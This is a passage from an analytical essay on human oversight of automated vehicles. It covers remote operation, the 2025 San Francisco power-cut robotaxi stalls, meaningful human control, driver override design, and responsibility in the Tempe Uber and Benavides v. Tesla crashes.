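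Sometimes it is unacceptably risky either to leave the car where it stopped or to move it. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car shouldn't drive itself on a road where its only available stop could leave the operator with that choice.

### Remote driving only where the car can stop itself

Brettin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to remote operation in a May 2026 proposal. In their opening example, a car reaches roadworks its system can't handle. A remote operator guides it through, and the system takes over again at the far end. If the connection fails halfway, the car has to stop itself among the cones and workers, using a system its designers hadn't built for roadworks.

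Companies usually choose where to allow remote driving by measuring network coverage. Some researchers would also lower the speed where the connection is weak, or require the operator to keep enough clear road ahead for the car to brake. But no company can guarantee the connection, because it depends on mobile masts that the company doesn't control and on how many other people are using the network. A second network helps, but the connection still depends on both.

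Brettin and colleagues propose a different boundary, under which an operator may advise or drive a car only where the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without any connection. They favour a dedicated on-board system for this, which might be able to pull over safely in roadworks even if the main system couldn't drive through them. The connection would then affect how often the car has to stop, but safety would depend on equipment the manufacturer can test.

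An ordinary Level 2 function wouldn't be enough, because losing the connection removes the only person who could supervise it.

The drawback is that remote operators could no longer help everywhere the software fails, which is one of the main reasons to have them. The stopping system must also recognise cones, workers and temporary lanes, so some of the original difficulty remains. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example but don't test it on the road. They also leave open exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

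Even so, the principle is sound, because a plan for losing the connection shouldn't depend on the connection. Germany's new ordinance on remote driving partly addresses this. It requires companies to define where their vehicles will operate, including network coverage, and to provide a minimal risk manoeuvre, but doesn't specify in detail how that manoeuvre must work. German law on autonomous cars also requires a car to put itself into a minimal risk condition when it reaches its limits, so it is unclear whether the car may continue with remote help.

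### When many cars need help at once

A few remote operators can advise many cars because most cars don't need help most of the time. Suppose a company has 100 cars, and each makes one two-minute request every ten hours. Together they make ten requests an hour, which take 20 minutes to answer, or a third of one operator's time. If three operators are on duty and requests arrive independently, only about 1 request in 200 has to wait, according to the Erlang C formula that call centres use to plan staffing.

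Suppose the traffic lights fail and 30 cars request help at once. The requests add up to 60 minutes of work, so the three operators need 20 minutes to clear the queue. On average, a car waits nine minutes before anyone looks at its request, and the last three cars wait 18 minutes. Answering every request immediately would take 30 operators, 90 times the number needed for the average workload.

If the lights stay off, the queue may never clear. Suppose each car drives for ten minutes after getting an answer, then reaches another dark junction and sends another request. Three operators can answer 1.5 requests a minute, so each of the 30 cars gets an answer only once every 20 minutes. Even if no car malfunctions and no operator makes a mistake, the cars spend half their time stopped.

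Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 operators on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough, since many cars are parked at any given time and most answers take seconds. But all seven companies refused to disclose how often operators step in, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the staff could handle.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request an operator's confirmation that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

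According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the cars coped for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests to operators began to far exceed their usual volume. Some cars waited at dark junctions until an operator answered, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and after the rest someone had to retrieve it.

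The figure of more than 1,500 counts stops, though some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), describe it as the number of stalled cars. The Voice of San Francisco notes that some cars stopped more than once, and Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

The city's agencies checked their own records for the same regulator, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

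| | Waymo's account | City records |
|---|---|---|
| First trouble | No notable issues in the first hours; requests surged at about 5 pm | A Waymo car was in the way when firefighters reached the substation at about 2.20 pm |
| After the suspension | Waymo sped up efforts to park cars or return them to depots | Most incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm |
| Cars moved by first responders | Two that Waymo knew of | At least four |
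| Delays to others | Some added congestion | An ambulance delayed by 40 minutes and a public transport vehicle by 41 |

The two accounts give the same sequence of events but differ on how much harm the stalled cars did. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number is probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than recording stalled cars. But SFMTA acknowledges that it can't easily separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. The best evidence would be the length and location of each stop, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined to tell a March 2026 hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

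Emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. These waits matter because the hotline is the obvious way to tell the company which stalled car is blocking an ambulance.

At the hearing, a member of the city's governing board criticised Waymo for relying on operators in the Philippines, where about half of them work. Their location is unlikely to have caused the delays. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds for operators abroad and 150 for those in the United States, so a round trip to an operator abroad takes about a fifth of a second longer. The cars waited for minutes because too many of them needed an answer at once.

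Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That is fair to the extent that each car followed its design. But the design made cars wait in junctions for answers that might not come, and Waymo's engineers could have changed that. According to a Stanford CIS post, some robotaxis were also blocking others. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive may release a car that is stuck behind one still waiting for an answer.

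Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as without power so that cars there send fewer requests. Reducing requests is better than just hiring more operators, as the staffing example suggests, but marking areas without power helps only during power cuts. Zoox, another robotaxi company, has a more general safeguard. It monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

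California tightened its rules in April 2026. Companies must now answer first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order cars to avoid an emergency area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company has two minutes after receiving an order to direct its cars out of the area, Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. These rules should help an ambulance crew reach someone at the company, but a car stuck waiting for advice may be unable to leave when ordered.

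Waymo's cars have since caused jams in San Francisco. The mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. Neither event proves that operators were overloaded. But a flood, like a power cut, can stop many cars for the same reason, so companies should staff for such events rather than for the average day.

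## Why should a human oversee automated driving at all?

Drivers miss silent failures, monitoring systems can't detect whether a driver has understood the road, and too many requests at once can overwhelm remote operators. Regulators still make a person responsible for supervising every Level 2 car and require one on standby in every Level 3 car. The four arguments for human oversight don't all support this arrangement. Some require a person who can act during the drive, while others only require engineers and regulators to make the important decisions beforehand.

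Three of the arguments are familiar from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists the corresponding objections to weapons that choose their own targets: machines will make mistakes that soldiers would not, it is wrong in itself for a machine to control whether someone lives or dies, and there may be nobody to hold responsible. The fourth argument is that drivers have a claim to control their own cars.

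### People catch errors that machines miss

This argument works only if the person makes different mistakes from the machine and notices a problem in time. Intervening must also prevent more harm than it causes.

Driving meets these conditions only partly. A person can make sense of an overturned lorry that the software has never encountered, but low sun can blind both the driver and the camera. On the test track described earlier, most supervising drivers avoided the object in their path, but some did not, so drivers are not reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

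Whether human supervision prevents more crashes than it causes depends on how often the system makes dangerous errors. Suppose every such error leads to a crash unless the supervisor catches it, and the supervisor catches 70% of them but causes one crash every 10 million kilometres by intervening unnecessarily. If the system makes a dangerous error every 100,000 kilometres, supervision prevents 70 crashes for each one it causes. If the system makes one every 20 million kilometres, supervision causes about three crashes for each one it prevents. At one error every 7 million kilometres, supervision prevents as many crashes as it causes.

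Some automated cars may already be safe enough to drive without human supervision. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rate of the company's robotaxis over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel to estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. The robotaxis had far fewer crashes that caused injuries. This is good evidence that a car can be safe without a supervising driver, but it doesn't show that a Level 2 car can, because manufacturers design Level 2 cars to depend on one.

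### Someone must be answerable

When a car injures someone, the victim can reasonably expect a person or company to explain what happened and put it right. This requires someone who knew or should have known about the risk and had the power to reduce it.

That person doesn't have to be in the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver, who may be too impaired to be responsible at the moment of the crash but is responsible for choosing to drink. Someone else can also be responsible, such as a person who tampered with the brakes. An engineer who approves a camera despite poor test results in low sun could be responsible in the same way.

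Driving can therefore meet this condition without live supervision. Simply naming the driver as supervisor doesn't meet it, because a driver who had no way of knowing about the fault has little to explain. (The next section covers blame and liability.)

### People at risk are owed a human decision

Some critics of autonomous weapons believe that a machine should never decide whether a person dies, however accurate it is. In driving, the same principle would entitle a pedestrian to have a human driver make that decision, but this assumes the driver has time to make it.

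In the glare case, if the stationary car becomes recognisable only 60 metres ahead, the approaching car reaches it in two seconds, which is less than the average takeover time in the pooled experiments. A driver who reacts in time acts more or less by reflex, without weighing anyone's life. Driving also differs from warfare in that nobody is choosing a person to kill.

People can still make the decisions that determine the risk, such as how fast a car may travel in poor visibility or when it may swerve. Those affected are owed human decisions on these questions, preferably public ones. Human driving has some moral value because a driver recognises the pedestrian as a fellow person, but most pedestrians would presumably prefer the car that is less likely to hit them.

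### Drivers have a claim to control their own car

The strength of this claim depends on what the driver wants to control. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic planning (such as choosing a destination), tactical manoeuvring (such as overtaking) and operational control of the steering and pedals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, observe that train passengers carry out their plans without controlling the speed or route. Drivers could likewise give up the steering and pedals and still carry out their own plans.

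The claim justifies control of the pedals only if driving matters to the driver and doesn't expose others to unacceptable risk. Many people enjoy driving, which is a good reason to let them switch the automation off, but not to let them drive at 70 mph in a residential street. Drivers can also waive their own claim, so it can't justify a duty to supervise.

Only the argument about errors supports continuous supervision, and it is strongest for systems that still make frequent mistakes.

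### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, that doesn't depend on a person being present. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls very little. They may not know enough to judge whether to press it, or may be unable to influence the decisions that matter most.

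The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this theory by treating the car, its users and its designers as parts of one such process, which leads to two conditions.

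The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, across a range of situations. Getting the right answer once isn't enough. For example, one piece of software distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It classified its test pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

We can apply the same test to the glare case by changing whether a car is in the lane. If the software reports an empty lane either way, its report is right on most days only because the lane is usually empty.

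The reasons can be those of the driver, designers, lawmakers or other road users. Engineers can make tracking easier by simplifying the environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists. UN Regulation 157 similarly limits automated lane keeping to roads without pedestrians and cyclists.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may hold them to account for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements, so the condition fails if programmers know the system's limits but think users are responsible, while users accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

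Users also have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do their job, as a pilot checks an aircraft. Designers must therefore make this check possible. A driver can't check how well a camera works in low sun, so the manufacturer has to measure it and tell the driver the result.

### Who controls the car in the glare case?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied these conditions to "dual-mode" cars, which switch between manual and automated driving. Their main example is the fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida, in which the Tesla failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road.

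They arrange reasons on a scale from proximal, such as an intention to brake now, to distal, such as a plan to get home safely or a traffic law. The Tesla responded well to proximal reasons, because it would have slowed down if the driver had braked. But it failed to serve the driver's plan to arrive safely. It didn't detect the lorry or that the driver wasn't going to intervene, so it didn't slow down to compensate.

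The automatic stop in UN Regulation 171 now addresses the second failure, but it may begin far too late to avoid a lorry already crossing the road.

The table applies the two conditions to the glare case.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, if the system detects the glare | Depends on the driver responding to the warning | Met if the car slows down, requests a takeover and can stop by itself |
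| Tracking, if it doesn't | Fails unless the driver sees the stationary car and brakes | Fails, because nobody has to be watching |
| Tracing | Doubtful if engineers know the camera's limits but the driver carries the responsibility | Met if people at the manufacturer understand the limits and accept responsibility while the system drives |

A Level 3 car can therefore be under more meaningful human control than a Level 2 car, even though the person in it does less. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reach the same general conclusion, that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car respond better to what people want. This advantage disappears if the system fails silently. To claim the advantage, a manufacturer has to show that its Level 3 system detects glare or has another sensor that can substitute for the camera.

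At Level 2, telling the driver about the camera's weakness would help with tracing, because the person responsible would then also understand it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn about manufacturers that know the limits of their systems, or of human drivers, but shift responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. A driver's signature on those terms does not show that the driver understood the role they accepted.

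### Objections to meaningful human control

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. The two conflict in the glare case. The driver wants to keep going because the road looks clear, but the stationary car is a normative reason to brake, so a system that tracked only the driver's motives would hit the car.

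Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons mostly as intentions and plans, so the criticism is fair. Defenders can accept it and require the car to track normative reasons. Someone must then decide which reasons count and how much, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already acknowledge that people can disagree about this.

Veluwenkamp's other objection is that tracking may not identify who is responsible. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason to prevent harm is a reason for everyone. The stationary car is then as much a reason for the designer and the regulator as for the driver, so showing that the system tracked it doesn't identify which of them is responsible. Defenders of tracking could reject those theories, or go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person. Veluwenkamp prefers to use only the tracing condition to determine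 who is responsible. This is the best of the three replies, because it keeps tracking as a test of how the car behaves without using it to assign blame.

Meaningful human control was meant to solve the problem of responsibility gaps, where blame is appropriate but nobody can be blamed. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that the idea of such a gap is incoherent. If blame is appropriate, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. In their view, either the event was an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or someone is indirectly to blame, such as a negligent engineer.

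Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a "control gap", where a person or machine has less control than it should and exposes others to unacceptable risk. Their example of a blameless accident is a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes. A camera blinded by the sun may not be equally excusable. They allow the acceptable risk to be lower for machines, since we may forgive a natural human weakness without forgiving a similar one in a machine. The driver can't replace her eyes, but a manufacturer can add a different sensor or restrict where the system operates.

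Their argument is persuasive about blame, but someone still needs to answer for what happened. A company can owe a bereaved family an explanation even if no individual deserves blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) takes a milder position, dividing the traditional idea of a responsibility gap into a problem of knowledge and a problem of control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves list meaningful human control as one way to close control gaps, along with safety engineering and social control.

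A more practical objection is that the concept stretches "control" so far that any regulated car could qualify. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) defends the broad use, arguing that people can remain in control while the driver's operational role shrinks. This is reasonable as long as the conditions for control can go unmet, as they do in the glare case, and a manufacturer can't satisfy them just by pointing out that humans wrote the software.

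Meaningful human control is also difficult to measure. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, combined expert interviews, studies of drivers' experiences and a simulator experiment. Recorded driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking but couldn't establish tracing, which depends on what people understand and feel responsible for. Suryana predicts that nobody will ever be able to call a system "fully under meaningful human control".

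Regulators therefore can't use the concept as a pass mark, but it can help them find weak points in a design. An approval authority could ask a manufacturer to name the people who understand each known limit and to show that those people have the power to act on it.

Another of Suryana's propositions, less encouraging for Level 2, is that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make them continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. A manufacturer that tries to make its system feel smooth and relaxing is working against that perception.

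### The case against requiring supervision

Critics of supervision argue that requiring it can cause deaths. A supervisor of a very reliable car may do more harm than good, as the calculation above illustrates. A blanket requirement would also keep driverless cars off the road even if they were safer than human drivers. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that once driverless vehicles are safer, human drivers will be the equivalent of drunk robots, and it will be wrong to let people drive.

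Requiring human supervision can also become an excuse for using a flawed system. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to justify using flawed algorithms. The same could happen with cars. If a system is known to work poorly in low sun, the manufacturer can fix the problem, but it's much cheaper to write in the manual that the driver must watch for it.

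Both criticisms are sound, but neither justifies removing the supervisor from today's Level 2 cars. These systems still make errors that drivers catch, so removing supervision without changing anything else would cause more crashes. Critics do show that an unreliable supervisor shouldn't count as a reliable safeguard. A manufacturer should have to show either that ordinary drivers catch the system's errors or that the car is safe enough when they don't.

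### Nobody should be assigned a task they cannot perform

This principle is attractive because it seems unfair to require people to do the impossible and unwise to rely on them to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include a version of the principle in the tracing condition, which requires people to be "technically and psychologically capable" of their tasks. But the principle needs a more precise definition before anyone can apply it.

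If "cannot" means that people sometimes fail, the principle would rule out ordinary driving. If "cannot" means that nobody has ever succeeded, the principle would allow almost any task, including the test-track task that many drivers failed. The principle also shouldn't excuse people who make themselves incapable, such as a driver who drinks before using a Level 2 system.

A workable version is that designers may rely on a person for a task only if ordinary users nearly always succeed at it under realistic conditions, or if the system can prevent serious harm when they fail. These conditions include a preceding hour of uneventful driving. The table applies this version to four tasks.

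| Task | Do people nearly always succeed? | Is there a backup? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a Level 2 system that often drifts in its lane | Probably, because frequent errors keep the driver involved | Some, such as lane-departure warnings | Passes |
| Notice a stationary car that both the driver and the Level 2 camera are struggling to see | No | Only if another sensor detects it | Fails without one |
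| Respond to a Level 3 takeover request within ten seconds | Most do | The car stops itself | Passes if the stop is reasonably safe |
| Advise 30 robotaxis that all request help at once | No, if only three operators are on duty | The cars wait | Fails if they wait in junctions |

The principle doesn't have to ban Level 2 systems that reduce crashes overall despite poor supervision. A manufacturer can and should still ask drivers to watch the road, because many of them will catch errors. The principle only prevents the manufacturer from assuming in its safety calculations that drivers will always catch them.

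### What the ethics codes and the AI Act require

In 2017 a commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. The rules allow automated systems only if they can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The commission thought that introducing them might even be morally required if they prevent enough harm, but it had doubts about forcing everyone to use them. The rules also call for systems that almost never need to hand control to the driver abruptly in an emergency, and that adapt to people instead of requiring people to adapt to them.

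In 2020, an expert group that included Santoni de Sio and advised the European Commission published 20 recommendations. The group wanted designers to allow for known patterns of misuse, inattention, fatigue and mental overload. It also asked for clear obligations for everyone involved and a fair way of attributing blame. The recommendations are not legally binding.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it.

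| | German commission (2017) | EU expert group (2020) | Article 14 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person oversee the system during use? | No, if it is safer than human driving and the car can reach a safe state alone | No, but everyone's obligations must be clear | Yes, in proportion to the risk and context |
| How does it deal with human limits? | Avoid abrupt handovers | Design for inattention and misuse | Help overseers recognise over-reliance |
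| Does it bind carmakers? | No | No | Not directly |

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars because the AI Act leaves them mostly to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Carmakers would have to comply with any such rules, not with Article 14 itself.

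The Commission should be careful about how much of Article 14 it copies. The article suits a bank employee who can spend ten minutes checking a loan decision. On a motorway, a person can't interpret the software's output in two seconds, and a stop button may leave the car in a live lane. The German approach is better suited to driving because it focuses on whether the car is safe when the person does nothing.

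### Who should have the last word?

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but "manually overrode" it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

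Fortune (2026) reports that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy (2026). The NTSB's preliminary findings establish that the driver pressed the pedal, but not why, and they don't give a probable cause.

Accounts also differ on what the system was still doing after the driver pressed the accelerator. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) states that pressing the accelerator "disabled" the system, but the NTSB writes only that the driver overrode it. The difference matters because some Level 2 systems continue to steer while the driver overrides their speed control.

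The victim's family is suing Tesla, claiming in part that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop, according to Transport Topics (2026). Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied on social media that the driver had overridden the system, reached 73 mph and still had the pedal pressed after the crash. Even if that fully explains the car's speed, it leaves open whether a car should obey such a command.

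There are good reasons to let the driver overrule the software. Software can detect obstacles that aren't there, as the thousands of complaints about false braking suggest, and a driver may need to accelerate hard to clear a railway crossing. It is also unfair to hold drivers responsible for a car that can override their commands. But drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and blocking the accelerator in that case is consistent with what they intended.

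Aviation has had disasters both when crews went against an automated system and when they couldn't overcome one. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although their collision-avoidance system had signalled a climb. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 Max aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data, and the pilots couldn't overcome it. Those crashes killed 346 people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the usual compromise for collision avoidance, in which pilots defer to the system in split-second emergencies but can override it when there is good reason.

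Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate their view with a simple rule under which the car follows the driver's immediate intention unless it conflicts with a more distal reason, such as the driver's plan to arrive safely or a law. They imagine a driver who comes across a crash and accelerates to avoid helping. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and assist. They stress that they aren't necessarily campaigning for such cars.

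In Katy, this rule would have made the car ignore the accelerator, because pressing it conflicted with the speed limit and with arriving safely. But the rule is too broad, because it would also let the car overrule a driver who briefly breaks the speed limit to escape a danger the software hasn't detected. John's case is even more worrying, because the car takes away his steering to enforce a duty unrelated to controlling the vehicle.

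Existing regulations let cars limit or override a driver's input in some situations. UN Regulation 171 lets the driver override a Level 2 system at any time, whereas Regulation 157 allows a Level 3 system to reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. New cars in the EU must have a speed-limit assistant, but drivers can override it by pressing the accelerator. A separate UN regulation covers systems that limit acceleration when the driver of a stationary car fully presses the accelerator with an obstacle just ahead. None of these rules would necessarily have helped in Katy, where a Level 2 car was already moving.

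The best arrangement is to give the driver and the car different kinds of control. The driver should always be able to brake, and to steer unless the car detects an imminent collision. The car should be able to limit acceleration when it has strong evidence of danger, because this is usually less risky than braking hard or taking over the steering. On a residential street that ends in a junction, a map and the speed limit would provide that evidence even if the cameras were blinded.

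Suppose the car in Katy had stopped accelerating at 40 mph. It would have had about 30% of the kinetic energy it had at 73 mph ((40 ÷ 73)²), though nobody can know whether the woman would have survived. A driver escaping a real danger could still have gone 10 mph over the speed limit. Continuing to press the pedal shouldn't override the 40 mph cap, since by Elluswamy's account the pedal in Katy was still down after the crash. A separate, deliberate action, such as releasing the pedal and pressing it again, would be a better sign that the driver means to go faster.

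## Who should answer for a crash that the driver failed to prevent?

When a driver fails to correct a car's mistake and someone dies, courts, insurers and the public must decide who should answer for the death. Answering for it can mean taking the blame, facing punishment or paying compensation, and these don't all have to fall on the same party. An insurer can pay for a crash that was nobody's fault, and a company can owe compensation even if none of its employees committed a crime.

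### Too little blame, or too much

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine if they can control it and foresee what it will do. But engineers who train a neural network don't write its rules and can't always predict how it will respond to a new image, and the user knows even less. Matthias concluded that some of the harm these machines do can't fairly be blamed on anyone.

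The opposite worry is that the wrong person gets blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where people hold a human responsible who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* lists the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner as examples.

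Either could happen in the glare case. Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and the sun hides the stationary car from both the camera and the driver until it is 60 metres away. Hard braking from that speed takes 56.25 metres, so the driver would have to start braking within about an eighth of a second ((60 − 56.25) ÷ 30), which is impossible.

If the manufacturer had tested the camera thoroughly in low sun and found no serious loss of range, there may be a responsibility gap. The driver was watching and the engineers were careful, but an unusual combination of sun and wet road still made the software fail.

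Now suppose the engineers had measured the drop in range from 106 metres to 60, and the company responded by adding a sentence to the manual. The police find that the system was on, that it recorded no fault and that the driver didn't brake in time. Prosecutors charge the driver, who becomes a moral crumple zone. The crash is the same in both versions, so distinguishing them requires finding out what the company knew.

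Blaming a Level 3 driver who received no takeover request would be even less fair.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a prototype automated driving system, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to intervene if the system failed. She had much the same task as a Level 2 driver, except that she was paid to do it.

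The NTSB reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings.

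With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to reduce false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while the test system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the car had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared from 23 metres away, it would have hit her at about 15 mph (√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) = 6.8 metres per second).

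Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on another phone.

| | Uber | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB's findings | Poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against complacency, which contributed to the crash | Failure to watch the road because of her phone, which was the probable cause |
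| Criminal case | A prosecutor found no basis for charges in March 2019 | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation |

The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks of the crash.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" who absorbed the blame for a badly designed system. This is only partly right. Vasquez had far more control than the driver in the glare case, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She was also breaking a company rule against using a phone.

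But Uber had made Vasquez's failure more likely. Several months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, leaving one person to watch a mostly reliable system for hours. It also recorded its operators on video but rarely reviewed the recordings, which could have shown an operator using a phone. Vasquez deserved some blame, but so did the managers who made those decisions. Only she faced charges, perhaps partly because it is easier to prove what one person did in a car than to trace a company's poor safety culture to a particular manager.

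### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged on a dark two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo suffered a brain injury and broken bones.

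McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road while the car kept steering. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a message on the display had warned him 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but neither braked nor sounded an alarm. McGee accepted that if he had been looking, he would have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

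The evidence against Tesla concerned what happened before the crash. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He had often cleared the lockout by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, then continued driving. Autopilot had already locked him out once on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on the road where he crashed.

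McGee testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road but thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes that belief to Tesla's marketing. The court record is less clear about the cause, since McGee had probably watched videos about the car, including one of people driving hands-free, but there was no evidence that he had heard Elon Musk's boldest claims.

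Michigan Public (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer conceded McGee was negligent but argued that Tesla had allowed him to be reckless. The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads, it didn't use a camera to monitor the driver, and its emergency braking didn't respond to hazards outside the lane. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a comparable 2019 car with all of these features. That test is demanding because one missing safeguard can be enough to make a design defective. General Motors' Super Cruise already worked only on suitable roads and used a camera to check the driver's attention.

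Tesla had a better argument about causation. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and they had no study showing that Autopilot makes drivers do so more often. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought the stricter suspensions Tesla introduced in its 2023 recall would probably have kept him from using Autopilot that day. A driver who has to steer is probably less willing to search the floor for a phone, but nobody can know what McGee would have done.

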